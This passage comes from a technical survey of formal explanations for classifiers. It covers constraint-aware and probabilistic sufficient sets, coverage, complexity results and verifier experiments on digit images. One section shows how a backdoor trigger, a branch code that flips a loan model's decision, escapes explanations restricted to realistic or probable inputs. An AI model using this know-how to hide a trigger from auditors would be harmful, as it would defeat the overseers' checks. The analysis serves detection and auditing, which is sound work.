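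In the sample of six people that Yu and colleagues use, every man who is not in a family is separated, and every husband is married. Under these two rules, sex and relationship together are sufficient, and so are sex and marital status. The contrastive explanations are now sex alone, and marital status together with relationship. The man cannot become married while staying outside a family, or become a husband while staying separated, so his marital status and relationship have to change together. Yu and colleagues derive this longer contrastive explanation from the first rule only, but it also requires the second. Without the second rule, the man could become a separated husband, and relationship alone would still be a contrastive explanation.

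The longer contrastive explanation is more useful because it describes a change that could happen. The shorter abductive explanation is only as reliable as the rules. For example, a married man who lives apart from his family would break the first rule. The model would predict a high income for him, even though he has the same sex and relationship values as the man in the example.

### New explanations that are not part of any old one

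Every old abductive explanation contains a new one, but a new one need not be part of an old one. Yu and colleagues show this with a majority vote among three yes-or-no features *a*, *b* and *c*. The model gives decision 1 if at least two of them are 1. The input is (1, 1, 0), which gets decision 1, and over the full feature space its only abductive explanation is {*a*, *b*}. Now add the rule that if *c* is 0, both *a* and *b* are 1. Five inputs satisfy the rule:

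| *a* | *b* | *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only one permitted input has *c* = 0, and it gets decision 1, so {*c*} is an abductive explanation. It shares no feature with {*a*, *b*}, and it is strange because *c* = 0 is a vote against the decision it guarantees. The table shows that {*a*} and {*b*} are also explanations, which satisfies the theorem's requirement that {*a*, *b*} contain at least one of the new explanations. The only contrastive explanation is {*a*, *b*, *c*}, because the one permitted input with decision 0 differs from (1, 1, 0) on all three features.

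Features can also disappear from explanations entirely. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model reports whether *a* + *b* + *c* is odd or even, and the rule is that *a* and *b* are always equal. Over the full feature space, the input (1, 1, 1) has one abductive explanation, containing all three features. Under the rule, *a* + *b* is always even, so *c* alone determines the decision. The features *a* and *b* appear in no explanation of either kind, although the model uses both to compute its result.

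### Explanations that name an unread feature

A model depends on a feature if changing that feature alone can change the decision on at least one input, even one that cannot occur. The majority vote depends on *c*, even though {*c*} is a strange explanation for it. But Cooper and Amgoud show in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* that a constraint-aware explanation can consist of a single feature that the model does not depend on.

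Their model has two yes-or-no features and gives decision 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0. The rule excludes inputs in which feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0. For the input (0, 0), the only explanation over the full feature space is feature 1. Under the rule, feature 2 is also an explanation, because feature 1 must be 0 whenever feature 2 is 0.

Suppose feature 1 records whether an applicant has ever missed a loan repayment, and feature 2 records whether the applicant has ever had a loan. Nobody can miss a repayment without having had a loan, so a model that approves everyone with no missed repayments also approves everyone who has never had a loan. "You have never had a loan" is then a formally correct explanation for an approval, even though the model would make the same decisions without feature 2.

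Cooper and Amgoud call such an explanation superfluous, and also describe a related problem, redundancy. One of their models gives decision 1 to anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, either feature is an explanation by itself. Given the rule that only women can be pregnant, the pregnancy explanation is redundant, because it applies only to people the other explanation already covers.

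The number of superfluous explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features, as a general example by Cooper and Amgoud shows. In a special case of their example, an exam has 20 questions and a "passed" field, which the examiners set to yes exactly when a candidate answers at least 10 questions correctly. A model admits candidates based only on this field. Over the full feature space, the decision to admit a candidate with 20 correct answers has one explanation, the "passed" field. If only inputs that follow the examiners' rule are considered, any 10 correct answers also guarantee admission, which adds 184,756 explanations. Cooper and Amgoud's formula for the total gives nearly twice the true number here, because it includes the "passed" field among the features it combines.

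### Choosing explanations by coverage

To remedy this, Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by their coverage. The coverage of a set of features is the set of permitted inputs that agree with *v* on those features. They keep a sufficient set only if no other sufficient set covers all the same inputs and at least one more. The next table applies this test to three of the examples above.

| Example | Explanation | Permitted inputs covered | Kept |
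|---|---|---|---|
| Loan history | no missed repayment | 2 | yes |
| Loan history | no earlier loan | 1 | no |
| Pregnancy | woman | 2 | yes |
| Pregnancy | pregnant | 1 | no |
| Majority vote | *a* = 1 | 3 | yes |
| Majority vote | *b* = 1 | 3 | yes |
| Majority vote | *c* = 0 | 1 | no |

In the majority vote, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 both remain because each covers an input that the other does not. In the exam example, only the "passed" field remains because it covers every candidate with at least 10 correct answers.

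Coverage can conflict with brevity. In the head-injury example, the four-condition explanation covers patients in age bands 1 to 5, while the three-condition one covers only band 1. Cooper and Amgoud's test would discard the shorter explanation. Gorji and Rubin had considered requiring the greatest coverage but decided against it for this reason, so they return both explanations.

The test also takes a lot of computation. To check that a set of features is sufficient, a verifier has to show that no permitted input is a counterexample. To check coverage, it also has to rule out every rival set, and for each rival it has to determine whether a counterexample exists. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this puts the problem in a complexity class that computer scientists believe is harder than the class for ordinary sufficiency checking.

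They therefore suggest a version that needs less computation because it considers only the inputs in a data set, which amounts to assuming that no other inputs are possible. The number of steps then grows no faster than the square of the number of rows, and the method uses only the model's decisions on those rows. But explanations for different decisions can contradict each other. For example, a data set of animals might support "it feeds its young on milk" as an explanation for classifying a mouse as a mammal, and "it lays eggs" as an explanation for classifying an eagle as a non-mammal. Both conditions are true of a platypus, which is not in the data set.

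Even with a complete set of rules, the coverage test does not always favour the feature that the model uses. Suppose a model approves every applicant who earns at least 2,000 euros a month. The bank's records also contain a "standard income" field that is yes for exactly those applicants, but the model uses only the salary. For an applicant who earns 2,500 euros, the explanation "the salary is 2,500" covers only people with exactly that salary, whereas "standard income is yes" covers everyone who earns 2,000 or more. The test therefore keeps "standard income" and discards the salary.

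Coverage cannot distinguish between two features that always agree. If a bank records every woman as "Ms" and every man as "Mr", sex and title cover the same applicants. Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping one explanation from each group with equal coverage, but their definition allows either choice, so an explanation of a model that uses only the applicant's sex could mention only the title.

A better selection rule would not solve this problem. A model that reads only sex and a model that makes the same decisions from the title agree on every permitted input. They differ only on excluded inputs, such as a man recorded as "Ms". Gorji and Rubin explicitly require that models that agree on all permitted inputs get the same explanations. No method that meets this requirement can show an auditor which of the two models reads the applicant's sex.

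### What a model reads and what its decisions can be inferred from

People often read an abductive explanation as a list of the features that the model uses. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a paper on models that classify the nodes of a network, defines explanations over the full feature space. According to the paper, requiring that no feature can be dropped identifies the inputs "the model actually relies on".

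Over the full feature space, the model uses every feature in an abductive explanation. To prove this, suppose the model does not use feature *i*, and let *S* be a sufficient set containing *i*. Take any input that agrees with *v* on the other features of *S*, and reset its feature *i* to the value in *v*. The decision stays the same because the model does not use *i*. The altered input agrees with *v* on all of *S*, so its decision must be *κ(v)*. The other features of *S* are therefore sufficient without *i*, so *S* is not minimal and *i* cannot belong to an abductive explanation.

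The proof depends on the altered input being in the perturbation domain. The full feature space always contains it. Epsilon-balls also contain it under the distances discussed so far, because resetting a feature to its value in *v* never moves an input farther from *v*. But rules can exclude the altered input, and then this step of the proof fails. In Cooper and Amgoud's two-feature example, resetting feature 2 of the input (1, 1) to 0 gives (1, 0), which the rule excludes.

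A constraint-aware explanation therefore lists features from which someone who knows the rules could infer the decision, whether or not the model uses them. Gorji and Rubin give the example of a decision tree that determines whether X has won a game of noughts and crosses. On one board, X has filled the top row and O has the two bottom corners. The decision has 8 explanations over the full feature space, 11 under the rule that a square cannot contain both marks, and 46 under the rule that the players alternate and X goes first. One of the 46 includes none of the three Xs in the winning row, only that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and that O has the bottom-right corner.

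This inference is correct for a finished game. Every line through O's corner contains an empty square, and O has made too few moves to complete a line elsewhere. A finished game with empty squares cannot be a draw, so X must have won. But the explanation does not show whether the tree had learned to recognise three Xs in a row.

Researchers have debated the same choice for SHAP, which gives each feature a score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in feature values that the calculation treats as unknown. Drawing them independently of the known features can produce unrealistic inputs but keeps the scores true to the model. Drawing them according to their relationship to the known features keeps the scores true to the data. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they found that one method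 worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) addresses the extreme case in which an analyst has the data and the model's predictions but cannot query the model. Explanations that are true to the model are then unavailable, so the method has to aim for explanations that are true to the data. An overseer who can run the model can choose between the two, but restricting an explanation to observed inputs gives up some of the advantage of that access.

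### A hidden trigger

An explanation's omissions matter most when somebody has tampered with the model. The bank's model, for example, approves an applicant who owns a home, or who earns at least 2,000 euros and has never missed a repayment. If its features also included a four-digit branch code, somebody could alter the model to reverse its decision whenever the code is 7391. No branch has this code, and it never occurs in the bank's data. Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor and the value that activates it a trigger.

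The applicant is again a renter who earns 2,500 euros and has never missed a repayment, and the branch code is 1204. Over the full feature space, every sufficient set has to include the code. If the code were free, it could change to 7391 and reverse the decision while everything else stayed the same. The comparison with a domain that contains only the codes in the data is as follows:

| Perturbation domain | Abductive explanation | Contrastive explanations |
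|---|---|---|
| full feature space | {salary, repayment record, branch code} | {salary}, {repayment record}, {branch code} |
| only codes that occur in the data | {salary, repayment record} | {salary}, {repayment record} |

The explanations in the last row are the same as the original model's. The two models agree on every permitted input, so, as with sex and title, no explanation that depends only on permitted inputs can show that somebody has altered one of the models.

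An analyst can introduce such a restriction without noticing. Audemard and colleagues distinguish two assumptions about categorical features. A closed-world assumption allows only the values in the data, which is reasonable for the colours of a traffic light. An open-world assumption allows for other values, which is safer for the colours of a shirt. The closed-world assumption hides the trigger in the branch code, even if the analyst sees the assumption as only a detail of the encoding.

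Excluding inputs that break a true rule can also hide a trigger planted in the model. For example, a tampered model might approve every application from a pregnant man. The rule that only women can be pregnant would exclude these applications from the check, but anyone could still enter that combination in an online form. A check for tampering therefore needs a perturbation domain that includes every input somebody could submit. A rule can safely restrict that domain only if the software enforces it before the data reaches the model.

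An explanation computed over the full feature space shows only that the branch code can affect the model's output. The code would also appear in the explanation if the model used it for a legitimate reason, such as different lending limits in different regions. The verifier's counterexample is more informative because it contains the specific value 7391 in an otherwise unchanged application.

### When a second model defines the domain

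Nobody can write down rules that separate photographs from other arrangements of pixels. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies the usual substitute, a detector model that labels each input as realistic or unrealistic. The perturbation domain is then the set of inputs that the detector labels realistic, so *C(x)* in the definition becomes "the detector labels *x* realistic".

Their running example is a decision tree that classifies small images as the digit 0 or the digit 1. Over the full feature space, a program can find an abductive explanation for the tree in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. However, an explanation for a 0 may contain superfluous pixels, because the pixels outside the explanation can form part of a cat or another digit, and the tree may classify the resulting image as a 1. A detector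 can exclude these images, but recognising every image of a 0 or a 1 may be much harder than telling the two digits apart, so the detector might have to be a deep neural network. With such a detector, finding an explanation for the tree becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP, which is an open question.

Amir and colleagues prove more generally that explaining a model with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. The proof turns any problem of explaining a neural network over the full feature space into a problem of explaining a tree with a detector:

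1. Take any network *g* and an input *v* to which *g* gives decision 1.
2. Build a decision tree that gives decision 1 to *v* and decision 0 to every other input.
3. Use as the detector a network that accepts exactly those inputs to which *g* gives decision 0.

For the tree, a counterexample to a set of features *S* is an accepted input other than *v* that agrees with *v* on *S*. The detector accepts exactly the inputs to which *g* gives a different decision from *v*, so the counterexamples are the same as those for *g* over the full feature space. The tree and the network therefore have the same explanations, and a fast method for the tree would give a fast method for every network. The detector rejects *v* itself, although *v* is supposed to be realistic. Changing the detector to accept *v* doesn't affect the proof, because *v* can never be a counterexample to its own decision.

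The increase in difficulty depends on the type of model and on the kind of explanation. Amir and colleagues' results for the smallest explanations include the following, where a linear model is one that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold:

| Task | Model | Full feature space | With a neural network as detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest contrastive explanation | decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
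| Smallest contrastive explanation | linear model | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | decision tree | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | linear model | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder. Here, even checking a proposed sufficient set requires searching for counterexamples among all the inputs the detector accepts.

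Whether a detector makes the task harder in this sense depends on the type of model. If the model is a neural network, adding a neural network as the detector leaves the problem in the same complexity class. A decision tree with another tree as its detector is no harder to explain than a single tree, because a program can efficiently combine the two. For a decision of 1, the combined tree outputs 1 for every input that is unrealistic or that the original tree classifies as 1. Its explanations over the full feature space are then the original tree's explanations over realistic inputs. Linear models cannot be combined this way, and adding a linear detector takes the problem of finding the smallest contrastive explanation for a linear model from polynomial time to NP-complete. One model can bound a sum of numbers from above while the other bounds it from below, so together they can encode the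 NP-complete problem of whether some of the numbers add up to an exact target.

Written rules can cause the same difficulty without any detector. Audemard and colleagues prove that finding one abductive explanation is NP-hard under arbitrary rules, even for a decision tree that performs only one test. The tree's decision can change only if some permitted input gives the other answer to that test, and finding such an input can mean solving an arbitrary logic problem. For simpler types of rules, the task takes polynomial time for any decision tree. These types include rules that link only two conditions, such as "anyone who earns at least 40,000 earns at least 30,000", and rules in which several conditions together imply another.

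These results all concern the worst case. In practice, Yu and colleagues found that their learned rules made abductive explanations faster to compute, because the rules left fewer combinations to check. With a learned detector, the explanation's guarantee covers only the inputs that the detector accepts. The explanation may contain superfluous pixels if the detector accepts unrealistic images. If it rejects a realistic image, the model may give that image a different decision without violating the guarantee. A detector trained on ordinary data may also reject inputs that contain a trigger, because its training data contained none.

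## Mathematical results: asking for most inputs and not all

A single unusual input can force a feature into an abductive explanation, however rarely that input occurs. Hard rules and detectors deal with this by excluding some inputs altogether. A probabilistic explanation instead weights each input by its probability and tolerates a limited share of failures. Let *P* be a probability distribution over inputs and δ a threshold between 0 and 1. A set of features *S* is a probabilistic explanation if

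$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big(\kappa(x) = \kappa(v)\ \big|\ x_i = v_i \ \text{for every feature } i \in S\big)\ \ge\ \delta.$$

This means that at least a share δ of the inputs that agree with *v* on *S* get the same decision. The distribution replaces the perturbation domain. If there are finitely many possible inputs, setting δ to 1 gives the ordinary sufficient set, with a domain made up of every input that has non-zero probability. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) gives an early version of the definition, which assumes yes-or-no features that are independent and equally likely to take either value.

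### Eight kinds of applicant

If salary counts only as high (at least 2,000 euros) or low, the bank's loan model has eight possible inputs. The numbers for the bank's actual applicants, in the last column of the table, are invented.

| Home | Salary | Repayment record | Decision | Applicants out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rents | high | clean | approve | 30 |
| rents | high | missed | refuse | 2 |
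| rents | low | clean | refuse | 20 |
| rents | low | missed | refuse | 20 |
| owns | high | clean | approve | 16 |
| owns | high | missed | approve | 2 |
| owns | low | clean | approve | 8 |
| owns | low | missed | approve | 2 |

The applicant in the first row wants to know why the model approved the loan. Suppose first that all eight rows are equally likely. Four rows have a high salary and three of them lead to approval, so fixing salary keeps the decision with probability 0.75. Among the bank's actual applicants, 50 have a high salary and the model approves 48 of them, which gives 0.96. The other sets work the same way:

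| Fixed features | All rows equally likely | Actual applicants |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| home | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| salary | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| repayment record | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| home and salary | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| home and repayment record | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| salary and repayment record | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the explanation is salary and repayment record if all rows are equally likely, but salary alone for the actual applicants. The repayment record is not needed for the actual applicants because only 4 of the 50 high earners have missed a repayment, compared with 22 of the 50 low earners.

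### Independent and conditional draws

The 0.96 depends on how the features are related as well as on how common each one is. Of all the applicants, 72 per cent rent and 26 per cent have missed a repayment. If a program fixes a high salary and draws the other two features independently at these rates, it gets a renter with a missed repayment 19 per cent of the time, so the probability of approval is 0.81. A conditional draw takes the other features from applicants with a high salary, which preserves the link between earning more and repaying on time.

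Independent draws have the advantage that an explanation never needs to include a feature the model does not use, because fixing such a feature leaves the probability unchanged. Conditional draws can bring in unused features. In the earlier example, fixing the "standard income" field alone would give a probability of 0.96, even though the model does not use it. As with constraint-aware explanations, the choice is between showing what the model uses and what its decisions can be inferred from.

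Conditional draws taken directly from a data set can also make features appear to guarantee a decision merely because they identify a single row. If nobody else in the bank's records shares an applicant's date of birth and postcode, every draw that fixes those two features returns the applicant's own row, so the decision stays the same with probability 1 whatever the model computes. A distribution learned from the data can avoid this by giving some probability to combinations missing from the data.

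### Relying on a learned distribution

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, learn the distribution with a probabilistic circuit, a model of how features occur together that can be queried quickly and exactly. They draw the free features conditionally on the fixed ones. Computing the exact probability that the decision stays the same is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers and distributions, so they use the classifier's average output instead. They search for the set of at most *k* features that, when fixed, makes this average favour the decision most.

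The average output gives a lower bound on the probability. Suppose the model approves when its output is at least *T*, the output cannot exceed *U* once the features in *S* are fixed, and the average output is *E*. In the worst case, every approved input has output *U* and every refused input falls just short of *T*. The probability of approval is then still greater than

$$\frac{E - T}{U - T}.$$

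With *T* = 0.5, *U* = 1 and an average of 0.9, the probability is above 0.8. To guarantee a probability of 0.99 this way, the average would have to be at least 0.995.

The bound is proved for the learned distribution, which Wang and colleagues assume to be accurate. A circuit that missed the link between salary and repayments would give 0.81 for the loan applicant instead of 0.96. An error in the other direction would overstate the probability and could not be detected from the calculation alone.

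On census data with 11 features, Wang and colleagues found that certainty required 4.30 features on average, while two features gave an average probability of 0.95. The standard deviation was 0.08, so some two-feature explanations fell well short of 0.95. They also tested Anchors, an older method that estimates the probability from altered copies of the input. On images of handwritten threes and fives, they set its target to 0.95, but its explanations reached only 0.66 under the circuit's distribution. Anchors does not sample from that distribution, which may account for much of the gap. An overseer therefore needs to know which distribution a stated probability refers to in order to interpret it.

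### Fixing one more feature can lower the probability

When all eight rows are equally likely, fixing the applicant's salary gives a 0.75 probability of approval, but also fixing the fact that the applicant rents lowers it to 0.5. The probability falls because fixing renting excludes home owners, whom the model always approves. Fixing another feature cannot break an all-inputs guarantee, because it only removes inputs from the check and so never creates a counterexample.

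The deletion algorithm relies on a sufficient set staying sufficient when a feature is added. This is not guaranteed when the decision only has to hold for most inputs, so the algorithm can return a larger set than necessary. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 unless exactly two of the features are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). With nothing fixed, five of the eight inputs get the same decision as this input. With any two features fixed, only one of the two remaining inputs does. At a threshold of 5/8, the algorithm starts with all three features, finds that it cannot free any of them, and returns all three, even though the empty set is sufficient.

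The usual response is to accept a weaker form of minimality. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call a set locally minimal if it reaches the threshold but removing any single feature would bring it below the threshold. In Arenas and colleagues' example, the set of all three features meets this definition.

The published procedure can return an explanation that is not even locally minimal, because it tests each feature only once. In the loan example, suppose the rows are equally likely, the threshold is 0.75 and the features are tested in the order salary, repayment record, home. The procedure keeps salary and repayment record, since freeing either gives 0.5, and then frees home. It returns salary and repayment record, although salary alone now reaches 0.75. The version in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026)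 avoids this mistake by repeating the tests until no single feature can be removed.

The compromise seems to make little difference in practice. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) cites earlier results for decision trees in which 99.8 per cent of the computed explanations had no smaller subset that reached the threshold. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) proves that, for linear models with independent features, no locally minimal explanation has such a subset.

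### Certain failure in a rare group

An all-inputs guarantee also covers every group within the domain, since a sufficient set stays sufficient when the domain shrinks. A probabilistic guarantee may fail within a group, which is the main objection to probabilistic explanations. Suppose 10,000 applicants share the values that an explanation for an approval fixes. The model refuses the 100 who have a foreign credit history and approves the other 9,900. Approval then holds with probability 0.99, yet the explanation is wrong for every applicant with a foreign credit history.

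If a group makes up a share *p* of the inputs that agree with the explanation, its failure rate can be as high as (1 − δ)/*p*, capped at 100 per cent. At a threshold of 0.99, a group with a 5 per cent share can have a failure rate of 20 per cent. Keeping failures to 5 per cent in every group with a share of at least 1 per cent would require a threshold of 0.9995. A group's share also depends on where the distribution came from. An explanation with a 99 per cent guarantee for the whole bank would fail 30 per cent of the time at a branch where 30 per cent of such applicants have a foreign credit history.

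An explanation that only has to hold for most inputs can miss a hidden trigger, such as branch code 7391 in the tampered loan model. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely, fixing salary and repayment record preserves the decision with probability 0.9999. An explanation at the 99 per cent level can therefore omit the branch code, although an abductive explanation over the full feature space must include it. An attacker would choose the code deliberately, so its low probability offers no protection.

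An overseer can compute the probability separately for each group of interest. That would expose the treatment of foreign credit histories only if somebody thought to check them, and nobody would think to check one unused branch code.

### Explanations short enough to read

Supporters of probabilistic explanations reply that an explanation guaranteed for all inputs may name too many features for anyone to read. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 features, each equal to 0 or 1. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the model gives decision 1 if the total is at least 1,250. When every feature of an input equals 1, guaranteeing the decision requires fixing 251 features, the first and any 250 others. If the free features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixing only the first feature preserves the decision with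 a probability above 0.999999. Few people would want to read a list of 251 features. Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest that more than nine is probably too many, citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how much information people can process, though Miller was not studying explanations.

The same example shows how much the one-feature explanation depends on the input distribution. The explanation fails when fewer than 250 of the other 999 features are 1. Independent coin flips would produce such an input less than once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. But if the features recorded past transactions, nearly all of them would be 0 for any new customer, so the explanation would fail for every new customer.

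Asking for most inputs instead of all also shortens explanations of trained models. For random forests and a threshold of 0.95, Izza and colleagues reduced the average explanation from 21.5 features to 2.9 on radar data and from 12.3 to 3.2 on German credit data. On a data set where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, the average fell only from 6.8 to 6.4, because changing any one of the counted features reverses the answer.

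Readability matters most to an applicant or a loan officer. It matters less to an auditor looking for rare failures, who can use a program to search a long list. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, likewise consider the strict guarantee most useful for safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may be crucial.

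### How hard it is to get an answer

Bassan and colleagues compare three kinds of sufficiency for neural networks. Baseline sufficiency replaces each free feature with one fixed value, such as black for a pixel. Worst-case sufficiency allows every value within an epsilon-ball. Probabilistic sufficiency draws the values from a distribution and requires less than certainty.

| Kind of sufficiency | Checking one set of features | Finding a smallest set |
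|---|---|---|
| baseline | one run of the model | NP-complete |
| worst-case | a verifier's proof | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| probabilistic | counting or sampling | NPᴾᴾ-hard |

NPᴾᴾ combines a search through many candidates with a counting problem for each one, and computer scientists believe its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Baseline sufficiency takes the least computation to check, but the answer depends on the replacement values. If they describe a home owner, the loan applicant's explanation is the empty set, because the model approves an applicant with those values. If they describe a low-earning renter with a missed repayment, the explanation is salary and repayment record.

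In the worst case, finding a set close to the smallest is not much easier than finding the smallest. For baseline and probabilistic sufficiency, Bassan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a set within a factor of almost *n* of the smallest size, where *n* is the number of features. The full set of features is at most *n* times as large as any non-empty explanation, so no fast method can guarantee a much better result than listing every feature unless P equals NP. For worst-case sufficiency, getting within a factor of almost √*n* is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. These results do not rule out methods that usually find short explanations without a guarantee, or training a network to produce its own explanations, as Bassan and colleagues do.

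Someone who needs only a set with no superfluous features is better off with the strict guarantee, because such a set can be harder to find at 99 per cent than at 100. Finding an abductive explanation for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can find such a set for probabilistic explanations with an arbitrary threshold, unless P equals NP. They identify exceptions, including trees in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) rules out good approximations of the smallest probabilistic explanation for trees in general.

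Checking a proposed explanation is much easier than finding one. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that the counting is hard only when the true probability is extremely close to the threshold, and that sampling handles the other cases. Izza and colleagues use a standard bound under which about 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of features. An overseer with a candidate set can therefore test it quickly if the model is fast and the distribution is easy to sample from.

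Linear models allow a fast search as well. Subercaseaux and colleagues rank the features by how strongly each supports the decision, and use sampling to find how many of the top features are needed. Cases near the threshold are hard, so the program picks a threshold at random from a narrow range around the requested one and, with high probability, returns a smallest explanation for it. They argue that a refused loan applicant would not care whether an explanation holds for 95 per cent of applicants with the same profile or for 94.9997 per cent. But their theorem assumes that features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its percentages do not describe real applicants.

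The 2026 paper by Bassan and colleagues avoids the difficulty more generally by looking for features that settle the model's decisions on average, instead of explaining one decision. It evaluates a set of features by drawing one applicant at random, drawing a second who agrees with the first on those features, and measuring how often both get the same decision. With equally likely rows, this frequency for the loan model is 0.56 when the two applicants share a salary level, and 0.88 when they also share their housing status. For the individual applicant, adding housing status had lowered the probability from 0.75 to 0.5.

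Adding a feature can never lower the average. If the model approves a share *q* of a group, two random members get the same decision with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This curve bends upwards, so splitting the group into subgroups can raise the average but not lower it. Deletion therefore works again, and when the distribution is a fixed data set, it finds an average explanation with no superfluous features in polynomial time for any model that is itself fast to run, including neural networks. A bank can use this method to find which features usually settle its decisions. Bassan and colleagues prove that the corresponding task for a single decision, such as one applicant's refusal, remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed data set.

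## Experiments on images: changing the size of the allowed range

With three features, the explanation at every epsilon can be worked out by hand. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the same exercise needs a verifier. Wu and colleagues used their system VeriX to do this for one image, a "0" from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They give epsilon as a percentage of the full brightness scale, so at 5% each free pixel can become lighter or darker by up to 5% of the scale. At 100%, each free pixel can take any brightness, so the domain is the full feature space.

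As epsilon fell from 100% to 10% and then to 5%, VeriX could free more pixels. At 1% it could free all of them, because no change of that size alters the decision, so the explanation was empty. The proof about smaller domains predicts this direction of change, but not the epsilon at which the explanation becomes empty, which depends on the network and the image.

Wu and colleagues also drew a map that colours each pixel of the image by the largest epsilon at which VeriX freed it. The map shows the shape of the 0. They leave the user to pick an epsilon that suits the application.

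Each colour on such a map belongs to a separate guarantee. A pixel with the colour for 10% can vary by 10% together with all the other pixels that are free at 10%, but not necessarily while the pixels with the colour for 100% take any value. In the earlier three-feature model, which has a margin of 2, features 2 and 3 can vary by 1 if feature 1 is fixed, and all three can vary by 1/3. But if features 2 and 3 rise by 1 while feature 1 falls by 1/3, the combined effect is 3⅓, which exceeds the margin, so the decision changes.

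### Small changes and realistic images

In a footnote, Wu and colleagues suggest that an appropriate epsilon can ensure that the verifier's counterexamples come from the distribution of the input data. They do not test this, and it is probably false for images.

An epsilon-ball limits how visible a change is, regardless of how likely it is. It lets every pixel change independently of its neighbours, so a counterexample at 5% may have scattered dark grey dots in the background, which is uniformly black in a typical MNIST image. A smaller epsilon makes the dots fainter but no more like handwriting. At 1%, the footnote is true of the "0" only because no counterexamples are left. Moving the "0" one pixel to the side, however, keeps the image realistic but takes it out of the ball, because some black pixels turn white.

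Some published experiments use an epsilon so small that the ball contains no digital photograph other than the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) used an epsilon of 0.001 for a network that classifies small colour photographs, because the paper found this network was not very robust. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 levels, which are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier treats brightness as continuous, and the explanations averaged 308 of 1,024 pixels after 1,000 seconds of computing per image. If the domain contained only images that a file could store, every explanation at this epsilon would be empty.

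### A proof and a sampling test on different domains

VeriX's explanations averaged 180.6 pixels for digits at an epsilon of 5%, and 357.0 of 1,024 pixels for photographs of traffic signs at 0.5%. These averages do not isolate the effect of epsilon, because the images and networks also differ.

For the traffic signs, the fixed pixels were mostly inside the sign, for example on the arrow of "keep right" or the number 50. For the digits, many were in the black background. Wu and colleagues explain that the network relies on the absence of white pixels there to rule out other digits, such as an 8, a 5 or a 2 when the image shows a 1. This account fits a large epsilon better than a small one. At 5%, a black pixel can only become very dark grey, so the counterexample contains no visible stroke of an 8.

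Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, the older sampling method. To test Anchors, they kept the pixels in each explanation and overlaid the rest with other images from the same data set. The decision stayed the same across all 1,000 overlays for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. They list VeriX at 100% in the same table, but this score comes from the proof inside the epsilon-ball.

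The two scores belong to different perturbation models. An overlay can replace a black pixel with a white one, which takes the image far outside a 5% ball. An explanation VeriX computed at 100% would provably hold under every overlay, but one computed at 5% might not. VeriX may still do better than Anchors on overlays, since its explanations are proven to hold at least for small changes. But they are also much smaller than the 494.9 pixels Anchors keeps for a digit, so an overlay can replace more of the image.

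Bassan and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they test both kinds of explanation for sufficiency in an epsilon-ball. At an epsilon of 0.01, only 25% of Anchors' explanations for digits and 17% of those for traffic signs were sufficient. At 0.001, only 3% of those for the colour photographs were. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since an incomplete verifier can miss sufficient sets.

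### Feature order and the strength of the verifier

Two explanations of the same image at the same epsilon can still differ a great deal. VeriX measures how sensitive the network's confidence is to each pixel by setting the pixel to zero in traffic signs and inverting it in digits, where setting a black pixel to zero would change nothing. Wu and colleagues compared ordering the pixels by this sensitivity with ordering them at random, and a complete verifier with a faster, incomplete one that only computes bounds. The table gives the average number of pixels in the explanation.

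| Order of tests | Verifier | Digits, 5% | Traffic signs, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| by sensitivity | complete | 180.6 | 357.0 |
| random | complete | 294.2 | 383.5 |
| by sensitivity | incomplete | 330.8 | 385.2 |
| random | incomplete | 467.4 | 400.2 |

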